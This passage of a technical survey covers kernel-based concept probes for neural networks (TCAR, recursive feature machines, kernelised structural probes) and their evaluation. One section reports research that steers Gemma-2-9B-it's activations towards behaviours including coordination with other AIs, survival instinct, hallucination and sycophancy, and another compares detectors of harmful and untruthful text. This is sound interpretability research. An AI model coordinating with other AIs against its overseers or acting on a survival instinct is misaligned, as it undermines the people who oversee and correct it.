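where h_i⁺ are the N samples with the concept and h_i⁻ the N samples without it. In the animal example with γ = 1/4, the density is about 0.20 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.20 at the lion and the cow. With a linear kernel it is zero everywhere, because both pairs have the same mean.

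A density near zero can mean that the two kinds of samples balance, so the input is ambiguous, or that no samples are nearby, so the input is unfamiliar. Reporting the two averages separately helps distinguish these cases.

The sign of the density gives a classifier, but scoring an input requires comparing it with all 2N samples. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a support vector classifier, which can use fewer samples, and define the concept activation region as the points it labels positive. For a class of images, the TCAR score is the share whose latent representations fall inside the region. If 90 of 100 zebra images fall inside the region for stripes, the score is 0.9.

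A similar score compares two concepts by dividing the number of inputs in both regions by the number in at least one of them. In the digit network, the regions for curvature and loops overlap, as expected from how people write digits.

### How well TCAR agrees with human annotation

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three networks. The first recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, with the concepts loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. The second labels heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECG) as normal or abnormal, with four concepts from cardiology. The third identifies 200 bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), with 112 visual attributes as concepts.

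For each concept, they fitted a radial basis classifier and a linear one to 200 positive and 200 negative training samples, and tested both on 100 held-out samples. The radial basis classifiers were clearly more accurate, especially in the later layers, where there are fewer units and linear separation is harder. The gap was much smaller in a second bird network, a ResNet-50, where the radial basis classifiers scored 89% and the linear ones 87%, each ± 1 percentage point.

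The Matérn kernel usually allows rougher functions than the radial basis kernel. In a kernel comparison on digits, it fit the training data perfectly but did worse than the radial basis kernel on held-out data. A region can therefore follow the training samples too closely to describe where a concept lies.

They then computed the TCAR and TCAV scores for every class-concept pair. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class's probability. The table gives each score's correlation with the share of the class that has the concept according to human annotation.

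| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | .60 |
| ECG | .99 | .74 |
| CUB | .86 | .52 |

TCAV linked American crows to yellow wings and failed to link the digit 2 to curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks learned the concepts as intended and that the TCAV scores did not reflect this.

The correlations also stayed high when the researchers altered the images. For the bird images, the TCAR correlation was .82 after they replaced each background with a random scene. For the digits, it was .90 when every test image contained a small perturbation designed to change the network's prediction.

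However, the comparison favours TCAR by design. TCAR is the share of a class that the concept classifier labels positive, so any accurate classifier produces scores close to the annotated share. On MNIST, the digit alone determines which concepts are present, so the true share is always 0 or 1. TCAR scores close to these values confirm that the classifier is accurate, which was already clear from the held-out samples.

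The heartbeat network has a linear last layer and only two classes, so its TCAV scores are all 0 or 1 and cannot reflect how common a concept is within a class.

The more serious objection, which applies to probes in general, is that TCAR describes where representations lie, not what the network does with them, because the score doesn't involve the layers after h. Suppose one unit responds to blue sky, the next layer gives it a weight of zero, and every photograph of an airliner has a blue sky. The TCAR score for airliners and blue sky could be 1, even though changing that unit would have no effect on the output. A sensitivity score along that unit would correctly be zero.

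Testing whether the network uses a region requires the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the gradient of the concept density could replace the concept vector in the sensitivity formula. Walker (2024) took a related approach in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, fitting one vector to the directions that join pairs of latent representations on either side of the border between two digits. Walker then measured how steeply each digit's output score changes along that vector. In almost all cases, the target digit's score rose more steeply than along an ordinary concept activation vector. This measure is proportional to the length of the vector, so the comparison is fair only if both vectors have the same length.

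### The prostate cancer case

Crabbé and van der Schaar also asked whether a network had rediscovered a medical grading system. They trained it on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5 using two Gleason scores, which describe the tumour tissue. The network received both scores but not the grade.

The researchers fitted classifiers to the penultimate layer, using 250 patients with each grade and 250 without it. The classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on held-out patients. Higher grades had higher TCAR scores for mortality. The researchers conclude that the network implicitly identifies the grades.

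The kernel here was linear, so the result doesn't depend on curved regions. The grade is also a simple function of two of the inputs, which weakens the evidence of rediscovery, because a layer that merely preserved the Gleason scores could allow the same accuracy. Fitting the same classifiers to the raw inputs and to an untrained network would help show how much the training contributed.

### Concept regions in language models

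Crabbé and van der Schaar included only a small test on text, using a network that classifies film reviews. A radial basis classifier was 87% accurate at distinguishing sentences with positive adjectives from those without, on 60 held-out examples. But the sentences without positive adjectives came from a collection of poems, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise poetry. Crabbé and van der Schaar left large language models to future work.

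*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) compared how well linear and nonlinear concept classifiers on Llama-3-8B predict whether the next word will be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The linear classifier's accuracy averaged 0.84 over the model's 32 layers, and the nonlinear one performed about the same.

This is only indirect evidence about regions of latent space. Saki Norouzi and colleagues first selected neurons associated with the parts of speech. For each sentence, they then gave the classifiers a list of zeros and ones showing which of those neurons were among the most influential. The selection may have made the task easy for a linear classifier, and the inputs don't preserve the distances between the original activations.

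Other work looks for regions without starting from a user's concept. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) decomposes language-model activations by their local geometry and uses a language model to describe the centre of each region from the text that activates it most. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a cluster of activations reflects meaning or grammar.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examined ten concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 50 prompts each, and found that the activations for a concept form coherent regions, often next to one another. The prompts for different concepts differed only in the concept word, so the clusters show that the word makes a consistent difference in these sentences. A concept's activations could be more scattered in ordinary text.

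Abdullaev and colleagues test most directly whether regions affect behaviour, by using the concept density to steer language models. They collect activations from answers that show a behaviour and from answers that show the opposite. While the model runs, they move its current activation a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the density. With a linear kernel, this direction is always the difference between the means of the two sets of activations, whereas with the radial basis kernel it depends on where the current activation lies.

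They tested six behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-it on multiple-choice questions, after a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour being tested. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows that behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | One fixed vector | Radial basis kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 8.69 | 39.51 | 40.19 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.05 | 33.82 | 43.45 |
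| Hallucination | 23.97 | 43.97 | 55.01 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 1.29 | 49.56 | 58.48 |
| Survival instinct | 43.68 | 43.56 | 43.83 |
| Sycophancy | 53.18 | 53.47 | 53.69 |

For three behaviours, the radial basis kernel raised the probability by 9 to 11 percentage points more than the fixed vector. It was barely better for coordination, and neither method had much effect on survival instinct or sycophancy. Each behaviour had only 50 test questions, so even the larger differences are uncertain. Still, the experiment tests how changing the activations affects the answers, which a TCAR score does not do. For at least four behaviours, the later layers respond to movement towards the target samples.

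Whether the improvement comes from locality is less clear. Abdullaev and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the stored activations, so half the pairs lie within σ of each other, and the typical kernel value is about 0.61. If all stored activations were equally far from the current one, the radial basis direction would be exactly the difference between the means. The advantage over a fixed vector must therefore come from differences in distance, or from the layer and steering strength, which the researchers chose using validation questions.

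## Recovering directions from a nonlinear expansion

With a linear kernel, the weighted samples add up to one vector w, and the score rises fastest along w at every input. A polynomial or radial basis expansion has no such vector, because its steepest direction changes with the input. A user who wants a direction to interpret, or a score for each feature, has to compute it from the fitted function. They can take the slope at a single input, average squared slopes over the training samples, learn which directions the kernel should stretch, or find a linear function with the same training scores. Each method discards part of the expansion. The product ab, which the polynomial kernel recovered from only four samples, is a hard case for most of them.

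### Local concept vectors

The concept density ρ at h is the average similarity of h to samples with the concept minus its average similarity to samples without it. The gradient of ρ at h points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so Crabbé and van der Schaar interpret it as a local concept activation vector.

With a linear kernel, the density is h·(m⁺ − m⁻), where m⁺ and m⁻ are the means of the two sets. Its gradient is m⁺ − m⁻ at every h, a single arrow for the whole space. With the radial basis kernel, the gradient is

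∇ρ(h) = (2γ/N) [Σ_i k(h, h_i⁺)(h_i⁺ − h) − Σ_i k(h, h_i⁻)(h_i⁻ − h)].

Each sample with the concept pulls the arrow towards itself, and each sample without it pushes the arrow away. The table applies both formulas to the four samples, with γ = 1/4. A = (1, 1) and B = (−1, −1) have the concept, and C = (1, −1) and D = (−1, 1) don't.

| Input | Gradient, linear kernel | Gradient, radial basis kernel |
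|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.12, 0.12) |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.12, −0.12) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.12, 0.12) |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.14) |

The first two radial basis arrows point at the nearest sample with the concept. From (0.5, −0.5), the arrow points away from C and directly at D, which also lacks the concept. Following the arrows from there in small steps leads to the origin, where the density and gradient are both zero. A local vector therefore gives the small step that raises the density most, but following such steps need not lead to the concept.

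The same gradient can show which pixels of an image contribute to a concept. By the chain rule, the slope of the density with respect to a pixel combines ∇ρ with the effect of that pixel on h. Crabbé and van der Schaar use integrated gradients, a method that adds up these slopes along a path from a baseline image to the real one. They can't apply it to the support vector classifier's label, which jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no useful slope.

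The gradient formula helps explain why Crabbé and van der Schaar's pixel scores often vanished when they kept only the support vectors. A sample at distance r from the input adds a vector to the gradient with length proportional to r·exp(−γr²). This length peaks at r = 1/√(2γ) and falls to less than a thousandth of the peak at r = 3/√γ. An input with no support vector nearby therefore gets almost no gradient, whatever the image shows. To reduce the computation needed to use all the samples, they limited each set to 250 and stored the latent representations. They also ran 1,000 trials to find a γ at which the sign of the density separated the two sets.

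The resulting scores had a correlation below 0.25 in absolute value with the scores for the network's own prediction. Random scores would also meet this threshold, so the result shows only that the two sets of scores differ. Comparing scores between concepts is more informative. On handwritten digits, the scores for loops and curvature had a correlation of 0.71, while on birds, the scores for striped and solid backs had a strong negative correlation. In the prostate cancer network, the two Gleason scores mattered most for identifying the grades, as expected, because doctors compute the grade from them.

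A local vector describes one input, and averaging many of them doesn't always give a useful summary. In the four-sample example, the gradients at A and B cancel, as do those at C and D, so the average of all four is zero.

### Recursive feature machines

Squaring the slopes before averaging them prevents this cancellation. The average gradient outer product of a function f is the d by d matrix

M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(h_i) ∇f(h_i)ᵀ.

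For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v. The eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction along which f changes most over the training samples. If f is linear, f(h) = w·h, then M = wwᵀ and the top eigenvector is w/‖w‖, which loses only the length and sign of w. If f is nonlinear, M also discards where each slope occurred. Because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, the user must check which of its two directions points toward the samples with the concept.

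A recursive feature machine uses M to change the kernel and then fits the function again. Beaglehole and colleagues run it separately on each layer of a language model, in four steps:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Compute the kernel matrix K from k_M(h, h') = exp(−√((h − h')ᵀM(h − h'))/L), where L sets the width, and solve for the example weights, α = K⁻¹y.
3. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at every training sample and replace M with the average gradient outer product.
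4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then take the top eigenvector of M as the concept direction.

The new M shrinks distances along directions where the function is flat, so two prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways become more similar in the next round.

Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, worked out what the repetition does when the predictor stays linear. They assume inputs that vary equally in all directions and outputs that depend on only a few of those directions. With unlimited data, the first update finds exactly those few directions, and later updates only change their weights. The procedure is equivalent to refitting a regression with a smaller penalty on the directions the previous fit relied on most, which favours functions that use few directions.

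In this linear setting, a single concept label depends on only one direction, which ordinary linear regression already finds. Under these assumptions, repetition doesn't improve the direction. Any advantage for a single concept must come from the nonlinear kernel, from activations that vary unequally, or from limited data. Cheng and colleagues also show that the error in the learned feature matrix shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). With d = 4,096 units and n = 400 samples, √(d/n) is about 3.2, so the result doesn't guarantee a small error for a typical concept classifier unless the constant in front of it is small.

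### Why the product of two coordinates has no top direction

The polynomial kernel fits the four labels with f(h) = ab. Its gradient, (b, a), gives a different outer product on each diagonal of the square.

| Samples | Gradients | Outer product, row by row |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| C and D | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) |

The off-diagonal entries cancel, so the average is the identity matrix. Every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and the average squared slope is the same in every direction, even though the function is a single product.

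Refitting does not help. The radial basis expansion with γ = 1/4 has the same symmetry and gives M ≈ 0.34 I. Using this M as the metric changes only the kernel's width, so the next M is again a multiple of the identity. An eigensolver will still return a top eigenvector, but its direction is arbitrary.

A small linear term breaks the tie in a misleading way. If f(h) = ab + 0.1a, the average becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1, and the top eigenvector is (1, 0). A reader who saw only this vector would conclude that the function depends on the first coordinate. But A and C have the same first coordinate and opposite labels, so that coordinate alone can't separate them. Nearly equal eigenvalues are a sign of this problem, so a report of a concept direction should include the gap between them.

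The matrix M is still useful in a larger layer. If f is the product of two units out of 4,096, M is zero outside the block for those two units, so its top two eigenvectors span the relevant plane. Beaglehole and colleagues accordingly allow several eigenvectors per layer when a concept depends on more than one direction. Within the plane, though, M is the same for ab and (a² − b²)/2, because the latter's gradient, (a, −b), also has an average outer product equal to the identity on the four samples. Finding the rule therefore requires going back to the fitted function.

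### Comparisons with linear extraction methods

In the first version of the paper later titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole and colleagues compared recursive feature machines (RFMs) with linear methods at detecting hallucinated, harmful, toxic and untruthful text. The table gives F1 scores for detectors that use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns of scores use the best single layer. For the other two, the researchers projected each layer's activations onto the extracted directions and trained a final predictor of the same kind on all the projections.

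| Task | One layer, RFM | One layer, linear regression | All layers, RFM | All layers, linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucinated answers) | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.939 | 0.931 |
| HaluEval, general subset | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| FAVA (hallucinations) | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.652 | 0.620 |
| HaluEval-Wild (risky questions) | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.628 | 0.619 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.689 | 0.798 |
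| ToxicChat (toxic prompts) | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.722 | 0.687 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.870 | 0.884 |

The RFM did better on four of the seven tasks with one layer and on five with all layers. It trailed most on ToxicChat with one layer and on AgentHarm with all layers, and both gaps were larger than any of its leads. Some differences were also well within the noise. HaluEval-Wild had only 50 test questions, and its scores varied by about 0.05 to 0.08 between random splits. Combining layers raised the RFM's score on ToxicChat by 0.156, more than the gap between the two methods on any task.

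Beaglehole and colleagues emphasise that the best activation-based detector for each hallucination task included an RFM. This is weaker evidence for RFMs than it sounds, because four of the eight combinations of RFMs and linear or logistic regression they tried included one. On ToxicChat with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the best activation-based detector used only linear regression.

Two comparisons from 2026 measure how well the directions steer a model. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* extracts directions in three ways for 11 tasks, such as writing in C++ or reasoning step by step. It adds each direction to the activations with either a fixed strength or a strength that a learned formula computes from the current activation. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the tasks and four models.

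| Source of the direction | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 66.2 | 79.3 |
| Logistic regression | 68.0 | 76.1 |
| Difference of means | 66.6 | 76.4 |

The choice of strength mattered more than the extraction method. The RFM direction was not the best on any of the four models when the strength was fixed, but it was the best on three and tied on the fourth when the strength was adaptive.

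The same researchers tested whether projecting onto the RFM direction can detect the concept. Accuracy averaged 93% to 97% across layers, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions. At the best layer for each task, the RFM direction reached 98% to 99%, but random directions reached 85% to 96%, so a high score at one selected layer is poor evidence that a direction represents the concept. The test didn't include a linear probe, so it doesn't show that the nonlinear kernel was necessary.

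Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, found an even larger effect from the choice of token. They used 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, and extracted each direction from 400 general statements, half of them with a prefix that activates the concept. All the prompts ended with the same four formatting tokens. With the RFM kept fixed, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which of these tokens supplied the activations. Choosing the token separately at each layer, based on its attention to the prefix, raised the rate to 78%.

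The best token also depended on the concept. The first of the four tokens worked for 75% of fears and the third for only 10%, but the third worked for 99% of moods. Linear regression, logistic regression, difference of means and principal component analysis showed a similar pattern. Davarmanesh and colleagues conclude that many concepts seem impossible to steer only because of such choices. A comparison of extraction methods at one fixed token may therefore partly measure how well that token suits each concept.

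### Learning the metric together with the weights

A recursive feature machine computes its metric from a function that it has already fitted. D’Agostino, Ilievski and Shoemaker (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces and Discovering Important Features with Gaussian Radial Basis Functions Neural Networks*, instead treat the metric as a parameter. Their kernel is

k(h, c) = exp(−½(h − c)ᵀP(h − c)),

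where c is the centre of a bump and P is a symmetric positive definite matrix. The ordinary radial basis kernel is the case P = 2γI. They write P as UᵀU and adjust U and the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty on each.

After training, the eigenvectors of P are directions in latent space, and their eigenvalues show how sharply the kernel falls along them. To score each original feature, D'Agostino and colleagues multiply the absolute value of its entry in each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, then add the products. When they fitted the function sin(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2), one direction accounted for nearly all the variation, and both features received equal scores. Changing the coefficients to 0.1 and 0.9 raised the second feature's score above the first's. For two interleaved half-circles separated by a curved boundary, the top eigenvalue was about 80% of the total, so a single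 direction would have left out part of the function.

The method was significantly better than all its competitors on seven of 20 tabular datasets, counting the better of its two versions. The penalty on the metric often mattered more than the penalty on the weights, which worked best at zero on nine of the datasets. These datasets had at most 64 features. For a layer of 4,096 units, P would have about 8.4 million free entries, so its directions would depend heavily on the penalty unless the training set were very large. The fitting problem is also nonconvex, so different starting points can lead to different metrics.

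The four samples show how little the labels may constrain P. With a bump centered on each sample, any positive definite P makes the kernel matrix invertible, so some set of weights fits all four labels exactly. The identity matrix works, and so does a matrix that weights the first coordinate 100 times as heavily as the second, even though the labels depend equally on both. Only the penalty or the path of gradient descent can determine which matrix is learned.

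The eigenvalues of P also describe the shape of the individual bumps, not the slope of the full function f. Many narrow bumps with equal weights, placed close together along a line, add up to a nearly flat ridge. P would then have a large eigenvalue along that line, even though the score barely changes in that direction. The average gradient outer product avoids this problem because it measures the slope of f itself.

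D'Agostino and colleagues also allow fewer centres than samples, placed by clustering or training. This makes the model smaller, but the centres no longer need to be real training samples, so the user may get a list of directions without the list of examples.

### Linear coefficients from a kernel model

Groenen and Greenacre want one coefficient per original feature, as in ordinary regression. For a latent representation, the features are the d units of the layer. Let H be the n by d matrix whose rows are the latent representations of the n training samples, and let s = Kα be the scores the expansion gives those samples. If K is invertible, the penalty ‖f‖² = αᵀKα equals sᵀK⁻¹s, so we can write the whole fitting problem in terms of s.

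They then look for a matrix A that makes HAHᵀ as close as possible to K. With H⁺ as the pseudoinverse of H, the least-squares solution is

A = H⁺K(H⁺)ᵀ.

If H has rank n, which requires at least as many units as samples, HAHᵀ equals K exactly. A linear function w·h with the penalty wᵀA⁺w then gives the same training scores as the kernel, with the same penalty value. The vector w contains the coefficients the user wanted.

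We learn little from this equality when H has rank n, because some linear function can then reproduce any n scores. The coefficients simplify to w = H⁺s, the shortest vector that gives these scores on the training samples, so the kernel affects w only through s. At λ = 0, every kernel with an invertible K gives training scores equal to the labels, so all such kernels yield the same coefficients, even if their fitted functions differ greatly away from the training samples. Concept classifiers often have a few hundred samples and thousands of units, so they easily meet the rank condition.

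Suppose the layer in the four-sample example has two more units. The third unit is 1 on A and 0 on the other samples, and the fourth is 1 on C and 0 on the others. H now has rank 4, and the recovered coefficients at λ = 0 are 0, −1, 2 and −2. They reproduce all four labels without any product of units. This linear formula and the radial basis expansion with γ = 1/4 agree on the training samples, but they have opposite signs for a new input at (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where the linear formula gives −0.5 and the expansion gives about 0.04.

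Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that a kernel model and its linear version can make different predictions for new inputs even when their training scores match exactly. They predicted the sugar content of apples from 255 spectral measurements, training on 119 apples in each of 100 random splits. The two models had identical training errors in every split, but the kernel model usually predicted the remaining apples better.

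With fewer units than samples, HAHᵀ only approximates K. Groenen and Greenacre measure this approximation by the "kernel accounted for", the sum of the squared entries of HAHᵀ divided by the same sum for K. A high value doesn't guarantee that the linear version keeps the function. For the original four samples and the radial basis kernel with γ = 1/4, the measure is 0.90 after centring, but both recovered coefficients are zero because the labels lie entirely in the 10% that the approximation drops. A user should therefore also compare the two models' scores.

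The second dataset had 975 people, with 48 groups of bacteria as features and Crohn's disease as the label. The median share of the kernel accounted for was 0.749. The table gives the median share of people that each model misclassified.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Radial basis kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Linear version of the kernel model | 17.3% | 20.0% |

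The kernel model reduced the test error by 4.3 percentage points compared with logistic regression, but the linear version kept only 0.6 points of that gain. The linear version's coefficients were shrunken versions of the logistic regression coefficients, though they varied much less across the 100 random splits.

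## What a better fit by a nonlinear kernel shows

On the Crohn's disease data, the radial basis kernel misclassified fewer people than logistic regression, and its linear version lost most of that advantage. When the inputs are latent representations, researchers often treat such a gap as evidence about the network. Their argument has four steps:

1. A nonlinear kernel predicts some property from h better than a linear kernel does.
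2. The gain does not come from extra capacity, better tuning or an easier training problem.
3. Therefore, the layer encodes the property nonlinearly.
4. The network uses the property in that nonlinear form.

A test on new samples can establish that the nonlinear kernel predicts better. The other steps need separate evidence, which is often missing.

### The kernelised structural probe

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) asked in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* whether BERT, an early transformer language model, encodes grammar linearly. They started from a 2019 probe by Hewitt and Manning, designed to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the words it depends on. The tree distance Δ_ij is the number of links between words i and j. In "the dog chased cats", "the" attaches to "dog", and both "dog" and "cats" attach to "chased", so "the" and "cats" are three links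 apart.

The probe learns a matrix B and predicts the tree distance as

d(h_i, h_j) = ‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖.

Training minimises the average of |Δ_ij − d(h_i, h_j)| over the pairs of words in each sentence. The predicted tree is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

White and colleagues replaced this distance with one measured in a kernel's feature space. For u = Bh_i and v = Bh_j, it is

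‖Φ(u) − Φ(v)‖² = k(u, u) − 2k(u, v) + k(v, v).

The linear kernel gives the original probe. Every version learns only B, so all have the same number of parameters. Unlike a kernel expansion, the probe stores no training samples and has no example weights, because the kernel only defines a distance.

They used the final layer of a multilingual BERT and up to 12,000 sentences per language. Besides the polynomial and radial basis kernels, they tried a sigmoid function of the dot product. The table gives the percentage of links that each probe recovered and, for two of the probes, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

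| Language | Links, linear | Links, polynomial | Links, sigmoid | Links, radial basis | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, radial basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 41.6 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 44.5 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
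| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The radial basis probe recovered significantly more links than the linear one in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 percentage points. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

They also suggest that the radial basis kernel did best because it resembles BERT's attention. Attention scores each pair of words in proportion to exp((Kh_i)·(Qh_j)/√d), where K and Q are learned matrices and d is the dimension they project into. The kernel has a similar form when every Bh has length one, so syntax might lie in a space that attention can use.

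The kernel resembles attention only loosely, since attention uses two different matrices and does not fix the vectors' lengths. The probe also uses the last layer, whose output does not go into any further attention layer. White and colleagues reply that BERT's skip connections carry most information from layer to layer, so the final representations should resemble earlier ones. They call the link to attention speculative and did not test it by changing the model's activations.

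### Why a linear projection can produce the same trees

With the radial basis kernel, the squared distance is

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖²/2σ²),

which always rises with the linear distance. At σ = 1, for example, linear distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.89, 1.32 and 1.41. So for any given B, both probes put all pairs of words in the same order. The predicted tree depends only on this order, and so does the rank correlation. A linear probe with the same B would therefore get exactly the same score as the radial basis probe on both measures.

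The improvement must come from training, which finds a different B. The radial basis distance stays below √2, so words two or more links apart always appear too close. Training keeps pushing them apart, but with less force as they separate. The probe can reach the target distance only for directly linked words. Training therefore concentrates on distinguishing linked pairs from all others, which the percentage of links measures.

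White and colleagues say this focus on nearby words may explain the kernel's weaker rank correlations. It could also explain the improvement in links without assuming any nonlinear encoding, because the radial basis probe is in effect a linear probe trained with a different loss. They credit the result to the kernel "in conjunction with regularization" (penalties on B), but do not report how much each contributed.

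The polynomial distance can order the pairs differently from the linear one, so a gain with that kernel would be better evidence of nonlinear encoding. The polynomial kernel recovered more links than the linear probe in English and Tamil but fewer in the other four languages.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce these experiments because they found the description of the distance unclear. They applied a function to each word separately and measured

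d(h_i, h_j) = ‖φ(Bh_i) − φ(Bh_j)‖, with φ(z) = exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²).

This φ is a feature map, not a kernel, because it takes one word and does not score the similarity of two. The product φ(u)φ(v) is a valid kernel, but not the radial basis kernel. Read literally, the formula reduces each word to a single number, so all the words would lie on a line and every predicted tree would be a chain. The code may instead apply the function to each coordinate of Bh, as the polynomial version (Bh + c)^d seems to do. That would also be a feature map, with a different kernel.

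On English sentences, Pal and Pawar's radial basis probe recovered 69.7% of the links from BERT's last layer, compared with 66.7% for the linear probe. On the larger version of BERT, the scores were 60.8% and 60.1%. They report no significance test. Since they changed the distance, their results are not a replication of the earlier finding.

### Whether the linear predictor had a fair chance

A nonlinear predictor can also fit better because the linear one was poorly trained. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) compared a linear probe, a small neural network and kernel ridge regression with a radial basis kernel on embeddings from CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text descriptions. One property they predicted was the spectral centroid, the average frequency of a sound weighted by the strength of each frequency.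 They expressed it in both hertz and semitones, a logarithmic scale.

The table gives R² on recordings of speech. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and always guessing the mean gives 0.

| Scale | Linear probe | Radial basis kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Hertz | below −1 | 0.89 |
| Semitones | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Martel and colleagues conclude that the centroid in hertz generally lies on a curved surface in the embedding space, while the centroid in semitones is approximately linear. Both scales describe the same property of the same recordings, so whether its encoding counts as linear depends partly on the scale of the labels.

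The linear probe's failure in hertz also looks like a training problem. The probe includes a constant, so it could have scored about 0 by ignoring the embedding. Martel and colleagues trained it by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, and with their optimiser each step changes a parameter by roughly that amount. About 35,000 recordings in batches of 256 give at most 14,000 steps in 100 passes, so a parameter could move by only about 14, while the average error was 1,193 hertz. The kernel avoided this problem because its weights came from an exact formula. Linear regression has one too, and using it would have made the comparison fairer.

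Their test with smaller training sets supports this explanation. On a large music dataset, the linear probe predicted loudness worse than a constant when trained on 4,200 recordings, but reached an R² of 0.89 when trained on 210,000. A probe with only 513 parameters should not need more than 4,200 recordings to match a constant, but more recordings also meant more training steps.

A well-trained nonlinear predictor can fit better than a linear one even when the relationship is nearly linear. Shahzad (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Learn Structure-Preserving Maps?*, compressed each image of a handwritten digit into a vector of eight numbers. He projected each vector onto four directions and passed each projection through a sigmoid to get four angles. A fixed formula turned the angles into 16 coordinates of a quantum state. He then trained models to predict the state from the eight numbers and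 measured how far the inner products between predicted states were from the true ones.

Kernel ridge regression with a radial basis kernel had an average error of 0.0144, compared with 0.0197 for the best of 24 neural networks. But linear regression explained 98% of the variance in the true angles, because the sigmoid curve is nearly straight over most of the range the data covered. The kernel's lower error is therefore compatible with a mapping that is only slightly curved. The comparison with the networks was also uneven, because Shahzad fitted the kernel directly to the true angles, whereas the networks learned from errors in the final state. He describes a training set and a test set but no validation set for choosing the settings.

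A worse fit by a nonlinear kernel is just as hard to interpret as a better one. In Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's experiment on GPT-2, the linear kernel beat the radial basis kernel by 30 percentage points on the same graph features. The radial basis result also varied more across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.16 compared with 0.03 for the linear kernel. On features from a small graph network, the linear kernel scored 0.609 and the radial basis kernel 0.583. The 30-point gap could reflect a poorly chosen γ or too few samples, since there were only 64 training graphs, with about 18,500 features each.

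The labels were also easy to predict without looking inside the model. A classifier that saw only six simple cues from the prompts, such as how often each name appeared, scored 1.000. With a second pair of corruptions that balanced these counts, the cue-based classifier scored 0.550, while the linear kernel on the graph features scored 1.000. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri decline to draw conclusions about kernel geometry from so few kinds of corruption.

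### Capacity, control tasks and tuning

White and colleagues matched the number of parameters, and acknowledge that this works only if the number is a good proxy for complexity. It is a poor proxy for kernel expansions, because every expansion over n samples has n example weights, whatever the kernel, even though the linear kernel may be able to fit only a few patterns of labels.

For kernel ridge regression, a better measure of capacity is the effective number of parameters, Σ_j e_j/(e_j + λ), where the e_j are the eigenvalues of K. In the four-sample example with λ = 0.1, it is 1.95 for the linear kernel and 3.54 for the radial basis kernel with γ = 1/4. A researcher could increase λ for the radial basis kernel until the two match. If the radial basis kernel still predicts new samples better, a larger effective number of parameters does not explain its advantage.

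Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, test whether a probe can succeed by memorising. The researcher gives each distinct word a random label and measures how well the probe learns these labels. A probe that does much better on the real property than on the random labels is called selective. White and colleagues did not use this check because it assigns labels to individual words, whereas a syntax tree describes a whole sentence.

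The check also works only if the same items appear in both the training and test sets. With 400 different photographs and random labels, no kernel can predict the labels of new photographs, so they all score at chance and the control cannot be used to compare them.

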